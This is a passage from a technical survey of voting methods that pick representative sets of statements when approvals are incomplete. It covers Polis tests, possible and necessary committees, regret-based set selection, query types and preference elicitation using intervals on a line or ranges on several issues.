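In tests on real discussions, the algorithm needed far fewer people than the formula requires. Halpern and colleagues used a version that needs fewer votes because it reuses earlier ones, shows promising statements more often, and makes a swap as soon as there is enough confidence that it is an improvement. They ran it on 13 Polis discussions with between 87 and 1,000 participants and between 31 and 1,719 statements. Each person voted on 20 statements, and the algorithm chose sets of five, seven and ten.

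The measure of success was the largest gain that any statement outside the set still offered. A gain below 1/k, where k is the number of statements chosen, proves extended justified representation (EJR), although a set with a larger gain may also satisfy it. The version that uses fewer votes met this standard in 83% of cases. In the rest, it came close enough to guarantee any group a third larger than the usual threshold the representation it is owed. Choosing the most approved statements fell short in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

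The difference was clearer in a test that combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for general US politics and one for conservatives. The test had 608 voters and 2,135 comments, so each person's 20 votes covered under 1% of the comments. When the ten most approved comments won, about a quarter of voters approved at most one of them. With complete information, the adaptive method reduced this share to below 10%, and the version limited to 20 votes per person gave a similar distribution.

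An important weakness of the Polis results is that most of the real votes were missing. The researchers filled them in with a prediction method before running the tests, which can distort the approval rates of whole groups. In a live discussion, this wouldn't be necessary because participants would cast the votes the algorithm needs. The researchers also removed statements that more than 60% of participants approved, because these make EJR too easy to satisfy.

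In a live discussion, a statement submitted near the end may not get enough votes to compete, so the organisers need a deadline for submissions. Another problem is that adaptive questioning lets early participants influence which statements later participants see, which can't happen with fixed questions.

### Sets that could win and sets that must

Organisers who can't ask voters anything more can still check what the existing approvals imply. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) extends possible and necessary winners to sets, called possible and necessary committees. Each voter approves some statements, disapproves of others and hasn't judged the rest. A completion fills in every missing judgement as an approval or a disapproval.

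They consider three kinds of missing information. A voter may approve any combination of the unknown statements, as on Polis. Or the organisers may know how the voter ranks the unknown statements but not where approval ends. Or they may know only part of that ranking. Under most of the rules in question, finding the winning set is already NP-hard when every approval is known, so Imber and colleagues fix k at a small number. The table shows how hard it then is to recognise a possible committee:

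| What is known about the unjudged statements | Most approvals | Chamberlin–Courant | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fast | NP-complete | Left open |
| Their full ranking | NP-complete | Fast | NP-complete |
| Part of their ranking | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives a set one point for each voter who approves at least one of its members. Here "NP-complete" means the problem is hard for at least one fixed k.

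Knowing more about voters can make it harder or easier to determine whether a set W could win, depending on the rule. If the most approved statements win and we know nothing about the unjudged ones, we can assume each voter approves all the unjudged statements in W and no others. If we know how each voter ranks the statements, approving one in W may require approving rivals ranked above it, so each ballot can involve a trade-off between helping W and helping its rivals.

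Under Chamberlin–Courant, W gets its point from a voter once that voter approves one of its members. Approving more of W's members can only help rival sets that share them. Without rankings, we have to choose which member each voter approves, and these choices interact. A full ranking settles the choice because the voter reaches the highest-ranked member of W first.

Necessary committees are easier to identify when k is fixed, because the test for necessary winners also works when it compares sets instead of single options. To check JR for a committee W, it is enough to count, for each statement outside W, the people who might approve it while approving nothing in W. If that count is at least n/k for any statement, the answers so far don't guarantee JR.

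### Minimizing regret over a whole set

Lu and Boutilier, in *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, extend their regret method from single options to sets when the ballots are partial rankings. They suppose that each voter benefits only from their favourite member of the set, as when a company offers several versions of a product and each customer picks one. The score of a set X is

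S(X, v) = sum over voters of the Borda points of their favourite option in X

and max regret has the same meaning as before, except that the rivals are other sets of the same size.

Incomplete ballots that leave the single winner undecided can still be enough to choose a set of options. Suppose the company in the example with five voters and three default policies can offer two of them and let users choose. Compared with A and B, the pair A and C could gain one point from voter 4, who has said nothing, but it loses a point from voter 3, who prefers B to A. No other ballot can favour A and C, so that pair can at best tie with A and B. The pair B and C always scores lower than A and B. The max regret of A and B is therefore zero, and the company can offer them without asking voters anything else, even though either could still be the single Borda winner.

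Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so Lu and Boutilier build a set greedily, at each step adding the option with the smallest maximum regret given those already in the set. With 40 voters, the greedy method took about six seconds to choose eight options out of 50, a problem with 537 million possible sets. In their tests, it almost always found a set with the smallest possible maximum regret.

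To choose questions, they adapt the current solution strategy and aim each comparison at the last option added and its strongest rival. They tested this on groups of 100 voters, choosing three of ten kinds of sushi and four of the nine candidates in Ireland's Dublin West constituency. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons per voter:

| Method | Sushi | Dublin West |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions, until regret is near zero | 10 | 8 |
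| Targeted questions, until regret is zero | 20 | 15 |
| Random questions, until regret is zero | 25 | 22 |
| Full ranking, by Lu and Boutilier's estimate | 34 | 29 |

The last row overstates the saving because it uses the rough formula m log₂ m. A standard merge sort never needs more than 25 comparisons for ten options or 21 for nine. Against those figures, targeted questions save only 20% to 30% if the group insists on zero regret, and about 60% if it accepts a near-optimal set.

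This score rewards variety but ignores proportions. With 60 A supporters and 40 B supporters, it reaches its maximum once the set contains one A and one B, regardless of which camp gets the other three seats. That makes sense when each user will pick one option for themselves, but less sense for a constitution, where every rule applies to everybody.

### Splitting the list in half

*Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) compares types of question for finding the k options with the highest Borda scores when the organisers can ask voters for only a fixed amount of effort. A voter can name the best option in a group, the worst, or both, or can split the group into a better and a worse half. A question takes more effort when it has more options or requires the voter to form more groups, and takes the most when the groups are equal in size.

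In simulations with 100 voters choosing 50 of 100 options, splitting almost always gave the most accurate set for a given budget. It found exactly the right 50 with a budget of about 130,000 units, while some of the other methods needed ten times as much. But learning all 100 voters' full rankings by repeated splitting takes roughly the same budget. Splitting was therefore an efficient way to collect rankings, and smaller budgets gave only an approximate set.

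Splitting doesn't suit people who can judge only a few statements, because they must start by dividing the whole list. It also isn't designed for fair representation. With the 60 A supporters and 40 B supporters, the five highest Borda scores could all belong to A rules. All the methods did worst when voters' rankings were close to random or when half the voters ranked in the opposite order to the other half.

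### What structure can save

If approvals follow a known pattern, a few answers can reveal many approvals. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the options lie on a line and that each voter approves everything within some interval. The organisers can ask a voter whether all the options they approve lie between two given points. The voters belong to σ groups, each with a separate stretch of the line, and the organisers know the distribution from which each group's intervals come.

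The method first guesses a set whose members are spread evenly according to that distribution. Every voter then answers a few questions that test whether the guess satisfies PJR+. If the guess fails, the method collects everyone's full approvals and computes a suitable set from them. The result therefore always satisfies PJR+, and a failed guess only increases the number of questions.

*Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) extends this to d issues. Each statement has a position on every issue, and a voter approves a statement if it falls within their acceptable range on all of them. Each question concerns one issue, such as whether the voter would reject every project more focused on the economy than a particular one. This version satisfies the stronger EJR+, allows any distribution of ranges, and can estimate the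 distribution from a sample of voters if the organisers don't know it.

| Form of the approvals | Guarantee | Average questions per voter, by order of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | Core | log m |
| Intervals on a line, in a large electorate | PJR+ | log(σk) |
| Ranges on d issues, in a large electorate | EJR+ | d log(dk) |

The core is a stronger condition than PJR+. A set is in the core if no group of ℓn/k voters could name ℓ statements that give each member more approved statements than the chosen set does.

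The figures in the last two rows don't depend on the number of statements, but the first guess is likely to pass the check only if the electorate is large. For intervals, the number of voters must be of order k² log m. With the constants in the proof, choosing ten statements out of 1,000 requires roughly 2.5 million voters for the guess to pass 95% of the time. For ranges on several issues, the number of voters needed grows like k⁴. If the distribution is unknown and the organisers want to ask each voter only order d log(dk) questions, the number of voters needed can reach order m log m, unless similar statements always have similar support.

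Most of the practical saving comes from the structure. With three issues and 1,000 statements, 60 yes-or-no answers are enough to locate both ends of a voter's range on every issue, which reveals all 1,000 approvals. The guess-and-check step saves nothing more at that size, because choosing ten statements may require locating each voter relative to as many as 7,930 statements. It helps only when the list is longer than that. With a million statements, it reduces the answers needed per voter from 120 to 78.

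Both methods also need to know where each statement lies. That is plausible for a spending limit or for how strictly an assistant should refuse risky requests, but it is much less clear where to put "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", one of the statements in the Anthropic consultation. Whoever assigns the positions influences the result, because the methods infer most approvals from those positions instead of asking people.
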